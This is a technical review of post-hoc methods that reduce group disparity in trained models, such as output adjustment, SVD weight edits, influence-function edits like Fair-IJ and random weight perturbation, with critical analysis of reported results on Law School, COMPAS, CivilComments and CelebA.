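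The version by Xian and colleagues first sorts the scores into bins. Using fewer bins makes parity easier to reach but the scores coarser, and with a single bin everybody gets the same score. The method also works with more than two groups, lets the user allow some KS distance to remain, and can add random noise to protect the privacy of the people in the edit data.

Both methods need each person's race to correct a score. Zuo and colleagues assumed that this information would be missing, so they trained a second model to predict race and used its predictions instead. This is a serious handicap, because if 90% of students are White and the inputs predict race only weakly, the second model may predict "White" for nearly everyone. Nearly everyone then gets the same correction, and the gap hardly changes.

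Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) report in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that corrections based on predicted race generally fail to achieve parity. Chzhen and colleagues came much closer to parity using the true race. They applied their method to three types of model on another version of the Law School data, with White and non-White students as the groups. The KS distance fell from 0.09–0.15 to 0.01–0.02, and squared error rose by 32–40%. In Zuo and colleagues' test, the same method left a KS distance of 0.267.

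### The least possible cost of parity

When the group is known, the accuracy that must be lost to reach parity can be calculated exactly. Let f be the best available prediction, which is the average outcome among people with the same inputs and the same group. Any other prediction g has a squared error equal to f's error plus the average of (g − f)². Parity therefore raises the squared error by the average squared distance that predictions have to move from f.

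Let q_A be the score at a given rank in group A and q_B the score at the same rank in group B, and let p_A and p_B be the groups' shares of the population. The cheapest way to turn one distribution of scores into another keeps people in order, so everyone at that rank moves to some common score m. The cost at that rank is

p_A(q_A − m)² + p_B(q_B − m)²

This is smallest when m = p_A q_A + p_B q_B, the weighted average from the third step above. Substituting it leaves p_A p_B (q_A − q_B)², and averaging over all ranks gives the least possible cost. If both distributions are normal with equal spread, the gap between q_A and q_B is the same at every rank, so

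least cost = p_A p_B (μ_A − μ_B)²

where μ_A and μ_B are the groups' average scores. If the spreads differ, the cost rises by p_A p_B times the squared difference between the standard deviations.

In the example, parity raises the squared error by at least 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.0256. If the squared error was 0.10 before the correction, it will be about 0.126 afterwards. With groups of equal size, the minimum increase would be 0.04. Parity adds less error on average when the minority is small because few people's predictions have to change much.

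Reducing unfairness partway loses much less accuracy than removing it all. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) measures unfairness by squared distance and proves that leaving a fraction α of it loses (1 − √α)² times as much accuracy as removing it all. Halving unfairness therefore causes only about 8.5% of the full loss, or 0.0022 in the example.

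Chzhen and colleagues prove that, if race is known, correcting the best predictor's scores achieves exact parity with the least possible loss of accuracy. Xian and colleagues extend the proof to approximate parity. In theory, then, output adjustments don't have the limit that Zuo and colleagues attribute to their leaving the learned model unchanged. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) gives further theory on when output adjustment is optimal.

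The case for editing the weights is therefore strongest when race is unknown at the time of use. The minimum loss of accuracy is usually larger in that case, because a correction cannot always separate high scorers in group A from those in group B.

### The claim of a similar trade-off on Law School

The edit left less disparity than the output adjustments on Law School, but it added about five times as much error. A fairer comparison would use settings that leave the same disparity. Zuo and colleagues also ran the edit with looser caps on the difference in covariances. They set each cap by dividing the original covariance bound by the divisor in the table, so a smaller divisor means a weaker edit.

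| Divisor | Squared error | KS distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.277 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.267 |
| 50 | 0.079 | 0.246 |
| 100 | 0.085 | 0.241 |
| 150 | 0.088 | 0.237 |

With a divisor of 10, the edit leaves a KS distance of 0.267, the same as the output adjustment of Chzhen and colleagues. The edit's squared error is 0.070, against 0.061 for the output adjustment and 0.055 for the unedited network, so the edit adds two and a half times as much error for the same disparity. The method of Xian and colleagues, with a squared error of 0.062 and a KS distance of 0.258, beats the two weakest edits on both measures. Calling these results "similar" is too generous to the edit, especially since the other methods used guesses about race.

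All five settings of the edit keep the same tight cap on the difference in means, and some looser combination might do better. The edit also reached KS distances below 0.25, which neither output adjustment did with predicted race. Zuo and colleagues say the edit's main advantage is that it doesn't need race at the time of use, but in this test the other methods didn't use anyone's recorded race either. Those methods did need a second model to guess race, which an owner might not want to run for legal or ethical reasons.

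### Comparing the edit with a constant prediction

On COMPAS, the edit beat both output adjustments on both measures, but neither adjustment was a strong baseline there. Giving everybody a score of 0.5 would produce a KS distance of zero and, because the outcome is 0 or 1, a squared error of exactly 0.25, whatever the reoffending rate. The method of Chzhen and colleagues had a squared error of 0.403 and slightly increased the KS distance.

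That result probably reflects a fault in the implementation or the race predictor rather than a loss of accuracy that parity requires. The barycentre formula averages scores the network already gives to people in the two groups, so it should not produce such extreme errors. Zuo and colleagues also print the formula without the term for the person's own group. This is probably a misprint, because leaving the term out of the calculation would have ruined the Law School result too.

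The best constant prediction is the reoffending rate r, with a squared error of r(1 − r). Zuo and colleagues don't report r for their 11,001 records. In ProPublica's two-year file, which many fairness studies use, it is 45.1%. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that this file applies a two-year cutoff only to people who did not reoffend. Correcting this lowers the rate to 36.2%. The squared error of the constant prediction is 0.248 at the first rate and 0.231 at the second. Neither rate necessarily holds for Zuo and colleagues' larger set of records, but the two give a plausible range.

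The unedited network's squared error of 0.185 is lower than the constant's by 0.063 or 0.046, depending on the rate. The edit added 0.029, which is a 16% increase in error but eliminated between 46% and 63% of the network's improvement over the constant, which uses no information about the individual.

A harder test is to compare the edit with a lottery that gives each person the network's score with a probability of 51%, and otherwise the constant. The lottery multiplies the KS distance by 0.51, reducing it from 0.256 to 0.130, the same as the edit achieves. Its squared error would be 0.216 if the reoffending rate is 45.1% and 0.208 if it is 36.2%, compared with 0.214 for the edit. The edit would therefore be about as accurate as ignoring the information on a randomly chosen half of defendants. No court should use such a lottery, but a useful edit ought to beat it clearly. The method of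 Xian and colleagues, when it uses predicted race, does worse than the lottery even if the constant is 0.5.

The edit looks better on Law School by this standard. Xian and colleagues report a squared error of 0.677 for a constant prediction on their version of the data, but they predict the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 4 rather than the average grade. If the average grade were 3.2, predicting it for everyone would give an error of about 0.19. If Zuo and colleagues measure error in the same units, a lottery with the same KS distance as the edit (0.235) would then have an error of about 0.10, compared with 0.088 for the edit.

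A third dataset, Communities and Crime, covers 1,994 places in the United States, and the task is to predict their rates of violent crime. When the group is known, the method of Chzhen and colleagues cut a random forest's KS distance from 0.45 to 0.08, removing 82% of the disparity, while its error rose from 0.020 to 0.033. Generali Lince and colleagues give the error of a constant prediction as 0.055, so the forest lost 37% of its advantage over that baseline.

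### How far the edit is from the minimum cost

The formula for the least cost gives a rough limit for COMPAS even if the reoffending rate is unknown. An outcome of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. If the unedited network's scores match actual reoffending rates on average, their variance is the outcome's variance minus the network's error. That is at most 0.065, so their standard deviation is at most 0.255.

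Two normal distributions with equal spread and a KS distance of 0.256 have averages about 0.65 standard deviations apart, which here is at most 0.17. Full parity adds the most error when the groups are the same size, and even then it would add no more than 0.25 × 0.17², or about 0.007. The edit roughly halved the gap. Halving the distance between the averages adds a quarter as much error as closing it, or less than 0.002, but the edit added 0.029.

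These figures assume that scores are normally distributed and race is known, so they are only a guide. Some of the excess comes from not knowing race, and some may come from the edit itself, which reduces useful information along with the group difference. The test cannot separate these two causes because it includes no strong competing method that works without race.

One such competitor, from Generali Lince and colleagues, adjusts each score using the original prediction and an estimate of how strongly the person's inputs point to one group. The stronger the evidence, the further the score moves. On Law School and on Communities and Crime, its trade-off between accuracy and disparity came close to that of methods given the true group. It still needs a model that estimates group membership. They did not test it on COMPAS, so the result doesn't show how much of the edit's accuracy loss there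 was avoidable.

*Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods for yes-or-no decisions on the Law School and COMPAS datasets. Neither method needs a sensitive attribute at the time of use. On both datasets, a method that was given race achieved a better trade-off than either.

### What the experiment leaves out

After the edit, Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer for 50 epochs, compared with only 20 epochs of training for the whole original network. They report no results for the edit without this fine-tuning, or for an unedited network with the same extra training. It is therefore unclear how much accuracy the fine-tuning recovered, or whether it brought back some disparity, as a refit did in the *LEACE* experiment.

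The networks are small, with roughly 200,000 weights, about a third of them in the edited layer. Zuo and colleagues suggest that choosing the layers that contribute most to the disparity might improve the trade-off, but they tested only one choice. They also computed the edit from the original training data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the edit works for someone who has only a small separate sample. They report one squared error for everyone combined, so readers can't tell whether predictions became worse mainly for one group.

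COMPAS has problems as a benchmark because its records capture new arrests or charges, which depend on policing as well as behaviour. Bao, Zhou and colleagues argue in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) that such measurement errors, along with the discretion of judges and other officials, make datasets like this a poor basis for claims about real-world fairness. The COMPAS results can show whether an edit changes scores as intended, but they are weak evidence of its effects in court.

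Later work has used singular value decomposition in other ways but has not repeated these tests. *FairLRF* (2025) splits a weight matrix into smaller factors and estimates how much deleting each weight would change the model's error in each group. It then uses the difference between groups to choose which weights to set to zero. Sun and Troitskii, in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, decompose the change that fine-tuning made to a language model's weights and delete the parts with small singular values. Their method needs no group labels. Across three models and four classification tasks, it always narrowed the gap for groups on which the model had done poorly because of misleading correlations, by up to a factor of five, and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

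## Correcting weights by estimating the influence of training examples

The SVD edit treats disparity as a property of one layer's outputs, while another approach traces it to the training data. Suppose a lender could identify which past loans caused its network to score two groups differently. It could retrain the network without those loans, but it wants to avoid retraining. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, by Sattigeri and colleagues, introduces Fair-IJ, a method that estimates the weights this retraining would produce and updates the network to them in one step. The infinitesimal jackknife is an older statistical technique for estimating how a fitted model depends on each data point.

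### The influence of one example

Training minimises a loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the true outcomes, summed over the training examples. The gradient g of one example's loss has one entry per weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Each entry measures how fast one entry of that loss's gradient changes as one weight increases, so a network with D weights has a Hessian with D × D entries.

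At the minimum, the examples' gradients add up to zero. Each example still pulls on the weights, but the pulls balance. Now multiply one example's loss by a factor w, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the lender leaves the example out. A small change dw upsets the balance by g dw, and the weights θ have to move by some dθ that restores it:

H dθ + g dw = 0, so dθ/dw = −H⁻¹g

This is the example's influence on the weights. Leaving the example out changes w from 1 to 0, so it moves the weights by roughly +H⁻¹g. The result is approximate because the formula gives the slope only at w = 1.

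Let M be the disparity and ∇M its gradient. The example's influence on the disparity is then

I = −∇Mᵀ H⁻¹g

If I is positive, the example widens the gap, and dropping it should narrow the gap by about I. The edit adds up the steps for all the dropped examples:

θ_fair = θ + ΣH⁻¹g

Sattigeri and colleagues define H using the average loss instead of the summed loss. Each step then needs an extra factor of 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, but their printed formula omits it.

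A yes-or-no decision does not change smoothly with the weights, so Fair-IJ defines M as the gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities, or as the corresponding measure for equalized odds. It computes M on a separate validation set, and only that set needs group labels.

### A model with one weight

Suppose a lender predicts how far a borrower's repayment record will be above or below average. Its prediction is θ × x, where x is the borrower's years at their current address minus the average. The lender fits θ to four past borrowers, using half the squared error as the loss, and the best fit is θ = 0.2.

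| Borrower | x | Outcome | Prediction | g | Influence on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0.12 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.02 |
| R | −1 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.08 |
| S | −3 | 0 | −0.6 | 1.8 | −0.18 |

Each g is x × (prediction − outcome), and H is the sum of the x², which is 20. Among current applicants, members of group A have lived at their addresses two years longer on average than members of group B, so the gap in average scores is 2θ = 0.4, and ∇M is 2.

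Borrowers P and R widen the gap because both fit the pattern that people who stay longer repay better. Dropping them gives

θ_fair = 0.2 + (−1.2 − 0.8)/20 = 0.1

This halves the gap to 0.2 and raises the total squared error over the four borrowers from 1.20 to 1.40.

Retraining without P and R would close the gap completely, because the two remaining borrowers both have an outcome of 0 and the best fit is therefore θ = 0. The estimate moves θ only halfway to 0. It is much more accurate when only R is dropped (0.160, compared with 0.158 after retraining) than when only P is dropped (0.140, compared with 0.091). The error arises because H still includes the curvature of the dropped examples, and P and R contribute 10 of its total of 20. Dividing by the remaining 10 would give exactly the right answer in this model.

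### Choosing how many examples to drop

Sattigeri and colleagues prove that if the linear approximation were exact, the best choice would be to drop every example with a positive influence. That could be a large share of the data, and dropping more examples makes the approximation worse. In the proof, the predicted gap can also fall below zero, which a real gap cannot do. An edit that overshoots puts the other group ahead.

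Fair-IJ therefore ranks the examples by influence and drops only the top k. In tests on tabular data, Sattigeri and colleagues tried 40 values of k between 0 and 2,000 and kept the one with the smallest gap on the validation set, without considering accuracy. They also considered dropping only examples that increase both the gap and the validation loss, but found no consistent benefit in early experiments.

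### Approximating the inverse Hessian

A network with 10,000 weights has a Hessian with 100 million entries, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Fair-IJ saves some of this work by computing H⁻¹∇M once. Computing each example's influence then requires only the dot product of that vector and the example's gradient.

To avoid inverting H, Sattigeri and colleagues adapt a method called WoodFisher, which approximates the Hessian from the examples' gradients and updates the inverse one example at a time:

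new H⁻¹ = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹ggᵀH⁻¹/(N + gᵀH⁻¹g)

This still requires storing a D × D matrix. They replace it with two vectors by assuming that consecutive examples have nearly the same gradient. The assumption is doubtful, since a borrower who repaid and a similar one who defaulted pull the weights in opposite directions. The vector o starts as the first example's gradient, the vector k starts as the vector that H⁻¹ should multiply, and each further example updates both:

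new o = o − o(gᵀo)/(N + gᵀo)

new k = k − o(gᵀk)/(N + gᵀo)

Because gᵀo is a single number, the first line only rescales o, which stays parallel to the first example's gradient. The second line can therefore change k only in that direction. In a trained network the gradients average about zero, so even those changes nearly cancel. Followed as written, the procedure returns k almost unchanged, as if H⁻¹ were the identity matrix. The edit would then be little more than a gradient ascent step that increases the loss on the dropped examples.

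The edit may still be useful. Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, recommend replacing the inverse Hessian with a constant in large networks, where errors in the estimated curvature can outweigh its benefits. Sattigeri and colleagues also report that in tiny networks their approximate influence scores match the exact ones well, after rescaling to the same mean. The code is proprietary, according to the checklist published with *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, so outsiders cannot check whether it follows the printed formula.

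The approximation also gets the size of the step wrong, so Fair-IJ multiplies the step by a scaling factor. Sattigeri and colleagues chose the factor from seven values between 0.01 and 10, again using the gap on the validation set. In the four-borrower example, a factor of 2 would have reproduced retraining exactly. Forty values of k and seven scaling factors allow up to 280 candidate edits. Searching the same number of edits built from randomly chosen examples would have been a useful control, because it would separate the benefit of the influence scores from that of the search.

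### Results on tabular data and online comments

On tabular data, Sattigeri and colleagues edited a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. The task in the Adult dataset is to predict from United States census records whether a person's income exceeds a threshold. The edit reduced the statistical parity gap between men and women from 0.18 to 0.01. The task in the Coverage dataset is to predict who has public health insurance, using 2014 data on Black and white residents of California. The gap fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

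They compared these results with those of two methods that change the training and two that adjust the outputs, averaging over ten runs. Fair-IJ consistently reached smaller gaps. The other methods often achieved a better trade-off when applied to the edited network than to the original, so an owner could edit the network first and then correct it further.

The larger test used CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. The two groups were comments that mention Muslims and all other comments. Sattigeri and colleagues started from BERT, an older language model, and kept its weights fixed. They trained and edited either a classifier on top of it, called a head, or a few trigger tokens, which are learned vectors added to the input with every comment. They also tried trigger tokens with T5, a larger language model.

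| Model and edited part | Balanced accuracy, before and after | Parity gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, linear head | 58.4%, 57.1% | 0.246, 0.011 |
| BERT, non-linear head | 59.3%, 58.6% | 0.261, 0.008 |
| BERT, 4 trigger tokens | 57.5%, 55.2% | 0.268, 0.042 |
| BERT, 8 trigger tokens | 58.2%, 56.4% | 0.254, 0.071 |
| BERT, 10 trigger tokens | 58.3%, 56.6% | 0.234, 0.089 |
| T5, 4 trigger tokens | 59.9%, 55.2% | 0.170, 0.008 |
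| T5, 8 trigger tokens | 59.1%, 56.4% | 0.157, 0.002 |
| T5, 10 trigger tokens | 59.3%, 54.9% | 0.158, 0.004 |

With the non-linear head, the edit did better than training with a penalty on the gap, which left a gap of 0.054 at 58.2% balanced accuracy. A separate edit for equalized odds cut that measure from 0.326 to 0.126 and raised balanced accuracy slightly, to 59.8%.

Trigger tokens gave less reliable results. With four tokens in BERT, the remaining gap averaged 0.042 over five training runs, but its standard deviation was 0.060, so some of those networks must have kept a gap much larger than the average. The paper also reports a reduction on CivilComments from 0.17 to 0.03, but it doesn't name the model, and these figures match no row of the table.

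### How much accuracy there was to lose

Guessing scores 50% in balanced accuracy, and the unedited classifier with the non-linear head scored only 9.3 percentage points higher. The edit's loss of 0.7 points removed about 8% of that advantage. In T5 with four trigger tokens, the parity edit removed 47% of the advantage over guessing, and the equalized odds edit removed 72%, leaving a balanced accuracy of 52.8%.

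The lottery from the COMPAS comparison, which randomly replaces some of the model's answers with a constant answer, is also a useful baseline here. To reduce the non-linear head's gap to 0.008, the lottery could use the classifier on only 3% of comments, and its balanced accuracy would be 50.3%, far below the edit's 58.6%. For equalized odds in T5, the lottery would score 51.3%, not much below the edit's 52.8%.

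These classifiers were weak before editing. It is unclear whether Fair-IJ would reduce a strong classifier's accuracy more, since a strong classifier has more accuracy to lose but may also depend less on group. *Fairness Reprogramming* (2022) reports an accuracy of 92% and a parity gap of only 0.036 for an ordinary CivilComments model. Most comments are not toxic, so a model can have high plain accuracy and still miss many toxic comments, and the two studies may define their groups differently. Even so, the difference suggests that the initial gap of 0.261 is not typical of classifiers trained on this dataset.

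### Influence estimates in deep networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. Deep networks often violate both conditions. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared estimated influences with the results of retraining without each example. In a small network, the rank correlation was 0.97 when training used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when it did not. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

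The correlation was also lower in deeper networks. For the handwritten digit on which each network did worst, it was 0.87 in a small image classifier and 0.22 in the much deeper ResNet-50. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, correlations were below 0.15. Some of that mismatch comes from the retraining itself, because two further passes through the full data, with nothing left out, also changed the loss on individual test images considerably.

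Fair-IJ avoids the worst of these conditions when it edits a linear head, because fitting a linear classifier to fixed activations is a problem with a single minimum. Qiao and colleagues retrained a logistic regression and the last layer of a small network without each example in turn, and found that the measured effects had correlations close to 1 with the estimates. By contrast, the effect of a trigger token passes through every layer of the language model. This may help explain why those edits reduce accuracy more, although trigger tokens differ from a head in other ways.

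Estimating the effect of dropping many examples at once introduces a further error. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang et al., 2019) found that the predicted effects of removing groups of examples correlate well with the actual effects on real datasets, even when the predictions are far off in size. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows that the estimates tend to be too small when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more, and offers a more accurate replacement that takes little extra computation. Fair-IJ's scaling factor can correct this error if it is uniform, but not if it differs between examples.

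A more recent method corrects for the curvature that the four-borrower estimate got wrong. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) found that resizing the whole step to allow for the removed examples' curvature makes the estimates more accurate, and that splitting the removed examples into two clusters and resizing each cluster's step separately helps further. With 30% of the training data removed from a logistic regression, the estimates explained a larger share of the variation with two clusters (R² = 0.945) than with a single resized step (R² = 0.891). They removed examples at random, whereas Fair-IJ selects examples that all push the gap the same way, which could make the errors larger.

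*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) argues that practical influence estimates in neural networks approximate the effect of removing a training example while a penalty keeps the network's outputs and weights close to their current values. This differs from retraining without the example, but an owner who wants a small correction may prefer it. The owner can also measure the gap between groups after the edit, so a poor estimate need not lead to a poor result. But if the estimates are wrong, the list of dropped examples is not a reliable explanation of where the disparity came from.

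Influence functions are harder to apply to large language models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the calculation to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but used it to study the models rather than edit them. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that the estimates performed poorly in most settings. They blame approximation errors, uncertain convergence and, more fundamentally, the fact that changes in parameters do not necessarily correspond to changes in behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

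### Editing without the original training data

Fair-IJ cannot help an owner who lacks the original training data. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, found a way around this. Machine unlearning means removing the effect of particular examples from a trained model, originally to honour people's requests to delete their data. Chen and colleagues use pairs of outside examples that match except for the sensitive attribute, and apply the edit

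θ_new = θ + ΣH⁻¹(g − ḡ)

where g and ḡ are the gradients for the two members of a pair. For Adult, they make the second member by flipping the recorded gender or race. For photographs, they look for a similar picture of a person of the other gender.

Editing the last layer with 500 examples took 2.5 seconds on Adult. The edit reduced the average change in prediction from flipping gender from 0.0195 to 0.0005, and accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.9%. That is a large loss of accuracy for such a small initial bias. Flipping only gender also misses any disparity that arises through other inputs, such as occupation, so the result is weak evidence about statistical parity.

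The edit worked better on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where a network had learned to associate blonde hair with women. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 47% to 87%, while average accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 93.4%. The edit took about three minutes, compared with at least six and a half hours for the methods that changed the training.

Results on language models were mixed. A stereotype score of 50 is ideal, and the edit moved BERT's score for gender from 60.3 to 57.8. GPT-2's score for race got worse, from 58.9 to 60.4. However, Chen and colleagues report the same two scores for gender, so one of the entries may be a mistake. They also tested how many layers to edit, using images of digits whose colours were misleading. Editing the last layer raised accuracy from 51% to 71%, and editing the last two raised it to 74%, but editing three raised it to only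 61%. This fits the evidence that influence estimates get worse with depth.

### Graded weights instead of dropped examples

Fair-IJ either drops a training example or keeps it. Qiao and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because an example that widens the gap slightly is treated the same as one that widens it a lot. They trained a linear model on the Adult dataset, leaving out one example at a time, and found that an example's effect on the parity gap was almost unrelated to its effect on test loss (rank correlation −0.11). Dropping the examples that are worst for parity can therefore easily remove some that help accuracy.

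Their alternative changes each example's weight by its own amount, up or down. It chooses the changes that reduce the predicted gap most, with a penalty on large changes. The edit must not push the predicted gap past zero or increase the predicted loss on the validation set. The first limit prevents the overshoot that Fair-IJ's proof does not account for, and the second is meant to protect accuracy. A formula gives the solution directly, so this step adds less than 0.03% to the running time.

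Qiao and colleagues compared graded weights with dropping examples in nine unlearning methods, including a one-step influence edit much like Fair-IJ. Graded weights narrowed the gap more in every scenario they describe and usually lost less accuracy. On some small datasets, graded weights improved both fairness and accuracy over the original model. With more data, errors in the individual estimates accumulated and accuracy could fall slightly. They caution that they did not tune every method to its best settings, so the results support a comparison of the two weighting schemes but not a ranking of the methods.

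Other methods use only part of this approach. *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* (2025) edits models of networks of linked people or items, such as social networks. It uses the distribution of the data to choose which examples to remove. This avoids computing influence and allows a theoretical guarantee of fairness, but the method still needs the training data. *IFFair* (2025) uses influence scores to reweight the examples for a new round of training instead of editing the trained model. It did better than competing methods in 254 of 304 fairness comparisons.

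## Perturbing weights against a measured gap

Fair-IJ uses the training data to calculate which way to move the weights. A cruder approach is to change many weights at once, measure the gap between groups on the edit data, and keep the change if it helps. This requires neither the original training data nor knowledge of where the disparity came from. Savani and colleagues proposed three versions under the name intra-processing, each with a different way of choosing the next change to try.

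### An all-or-nothing score

All three versions optimise the same score, which is a candidate network's balanced accuracy if its gap between groups is below 0.05, and zero otherwise. The user can choose to measure the gap as the difference in approval rates, the difference in true-positive rates, or the average of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates. The average can hide disparity because differences with opposite signs cancel. If group A's true-positive rate is 10 percentage points higher than group B's and its false-positive rate is 10 points lower, the average is zero.

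Refusing everyone leaves no gap on any of these measures and scores 50%, so an edit has to beat that clearly.

The score also doesn't improve as the gap falls further below the limit. A network with a gap of 0.049 keeps its full score and one with a gap of 0.051 scores zero, so a search for the highest accuracy tends to end just under the limit. With 1,000 people in each group and approval rates near 50%, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.022, so a network that barely passes on the edit data may well fail on new people. Savani and colleagues had trouble keeping the gap below 0.05 on test data, which they attributed to having too few rows.

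### Random perturbation

The simplest version, random search, multiplies each weight by a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Most weights change by less than 10%, and almost none change sign. Each trial starts from the original weights, draws a new set of multipliers, and then picks the decision threshold that gives the best score on the edit data. The search keeps the best network from all the trials.

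A short calculation suggests when this should work. Let m be the rate at which the gap rises as one weight θ increases. For small changes, multiplying each weight by its random number q moves the gap by roughly

Σ(q − 1)θm

This sum is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √Σ(θm)². Suppose the gap is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.05. A draw must then lower the gap by three standard deviations to bring it under the limit, and about one draw in 740 will do so. If the standard deviation is 0.0375, the gap must fall by four standard deviations, and only about one draw in 32,000 will succeed.

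Random steps are less effective in larger networks. If the weights are of similar size, a random step changes the gap by about 1/√n as much as a step of the same length in the best direction, where n is the number of weights. The random step is therefore about 100 times less effective in a network with 10,000 weights, and more than 3,000 times less effective in ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights.

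### Searching one layer, or training a critic

The layer-wise version uses regression trees to guide the search instead of drawing weights at random. It fits the trees to predict the score from the weights, tries the weights that look most promising, and refits the trees with the result. This is too slow for a whole network, so it searches each layer separately and changes only the layer that gives the best score.

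Adversarial fine-tuning is the gradient method with a second network, called the critic, which estimates the gap in each small batch from the activations that enter the last layer. The critic's estimate m̂ has a useful gradient, which the gap in yes-or-no decisions lacks. The method alternates between improving the critic and training the original network to reduce

max{1, λ(|m̂| − 0.05 + δ) + 1} × loss

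where λ sets how heavily a gap counts and δ is a safety margin. With λ = 10 and δ = 0.01, an estimated gap of 0.14 doubles the loss. Below 0.04 the factor is 1, and the procedure becomes ordinary training on the edit data. Because the formula multiplies the two quantities, it puts little pressure on the gap once the network fits the edit data closely and the loss is near zero.

Savani and colleagues also adapted an existing adversarial method, in which the critic predicts each person's group instead of the size of the gap.

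### Results on tabular data

The tabular tests used COMPAS, the Adult census data, and a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing records, where the groups were customers above and below the age of 25. Each network had ten layers of 32 units. Savani and colleagues compared their methods with three output adjustments and averaged the results over five networks. One adjustment, reject option classification, flips decisions in one group when the score is close to 0.5. The other two aim to equalise error rates.

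They conclude that intra-processing clearly beat output adjustment, sometimes even on the measure an adjustment was designed for. But they published the results only as charts, and one reviewer of the conference paper asked for a table of accuracies. They acknowledge that the comparison also favours their methods, which were optimised for the score shown in the charts, while each output adjustment was optimised for its own target.

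Random perturbation also chooses a new threshold after every draw, and a new threshold alone can change a gap. The comparison does not include the original weights with a newly chosen threshold, so it does not show how much the random weights contributed to the change.

Two reviewers doubted that the slower methods did much better than random perturbation on these data. Another asked how large the edit data must be, pointing out that an owner with plenty of labelled data could train a new network with a fairness goal instead. Savani and colleagues recommend random perturbation as a baseline for later work. This seems right, because a method that does no better than random changes to the weights is of little use.

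### Disparity across random seeds

Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Post-Hoc Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, a longer version of the same study, measured how much disparity depends on the random seed that sets a network's initial weights. They trained the same network ten times on each dataset, changing only the seed.

| Dataset and groups | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates | Gap in true-positive rates |
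|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.855 ± 0.002 | −0.198 ± 0.011 | −0.082 ± 0.017 |
| Bank, age | 0.901 ± 0.002 | 0.047 ± 0.015 | −0.009 ± 0.051 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.669 ± 0.006 | 0.168 ± 0.016 | 0.194 ± 0.027 |

They say that disparity varied about ten times as much as accuracy, but the ratio of the standard deviations ranges from about 3 to 25 across their three measures and three datasets, with a median of 6. The COMPAS figures are also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the network's accuracy on that dataset as 0.641 ± 0.061. If that spread is right, accuracy varied more than disparity on COMPAS.

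Two networks with nearly the same accuracy can treat groups quite differently. On the bank data, the gap in true-positive rates had a standard deviation of 0.051 across seeds, as large as the limit the edits are meant to meet. Testing an edit on one trained network therefore gives only weak evidence of its effect, since a new seed might have changed the gap as much.

Savani and colleagues then looked for the weights responsible. For each of ten networks, they measured the gap in approval rates after 1,000 random perturbations and fitted a linear model that predicts the gap from the random multipliers. The model explained 86% of the variation on average, and a small fraction of the weights accounted for most of the effect. This would support the linear calculation above, but each network has at least 8,000 weights, and a linear model with more coefficients than observations can fit almost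 any data. The 86% therefore means little unless it was measured on perturbations not used in the fit, and they do not say whether it was.

The important weights also differed between networks, as expected, because the units in a layer have no fixed order. The fifth unit in one network may have the same function as the twentieth in another, so an owner cannot take the list of weights to change in one trained network and apply it to another.

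### Results on celebrity photographs

For the CelebA photographs, Savani and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 pretrained to classify everyday images. They trained only its final layers, on 40,000 photographs, to predict whether a person was smiling or young. Another classifier sorted the people into two groups, those with lighter skin and those with darker skin. The researchers dropped photographs for which that classifier's confidence was below 70% and checked 1,000 of the remaining labels by hand.

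Their tables cross out the score of any network whose gap was 0.05 or more. The figures below show only balanced accuracy, whether or not the network met that limit, and each range covers three random seeds.

| Method | Smiling | Young |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52–54% | 82–83% |
| Random perturbation | 53–59% | 78–80% |
| Layer-wise search | 51–53% | 75–89% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 91–92% | 91–92% |
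| Reject option classification | 52–53% | 83–85% |
| Equalized odds adjustment | 98% | 98% |
| Calibrated equalized odds adjustment | 49–52% | 80–84% |

Savani and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning suits large image models better than the other two versions. Their company, Abacus.AI (2020), reports in *Debiasing Facial Prediction Models with Adversarial Fine-Tuning* that the method raised accuracy and reduced disparity on both tasks, and calls the other two too weak for images. This fits the calculation for large networks.

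The three adversarial scores for smiling (0.914, 0.917 and 0.905) are identical to the three for youth, although all the other columns differ between the two tasks, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

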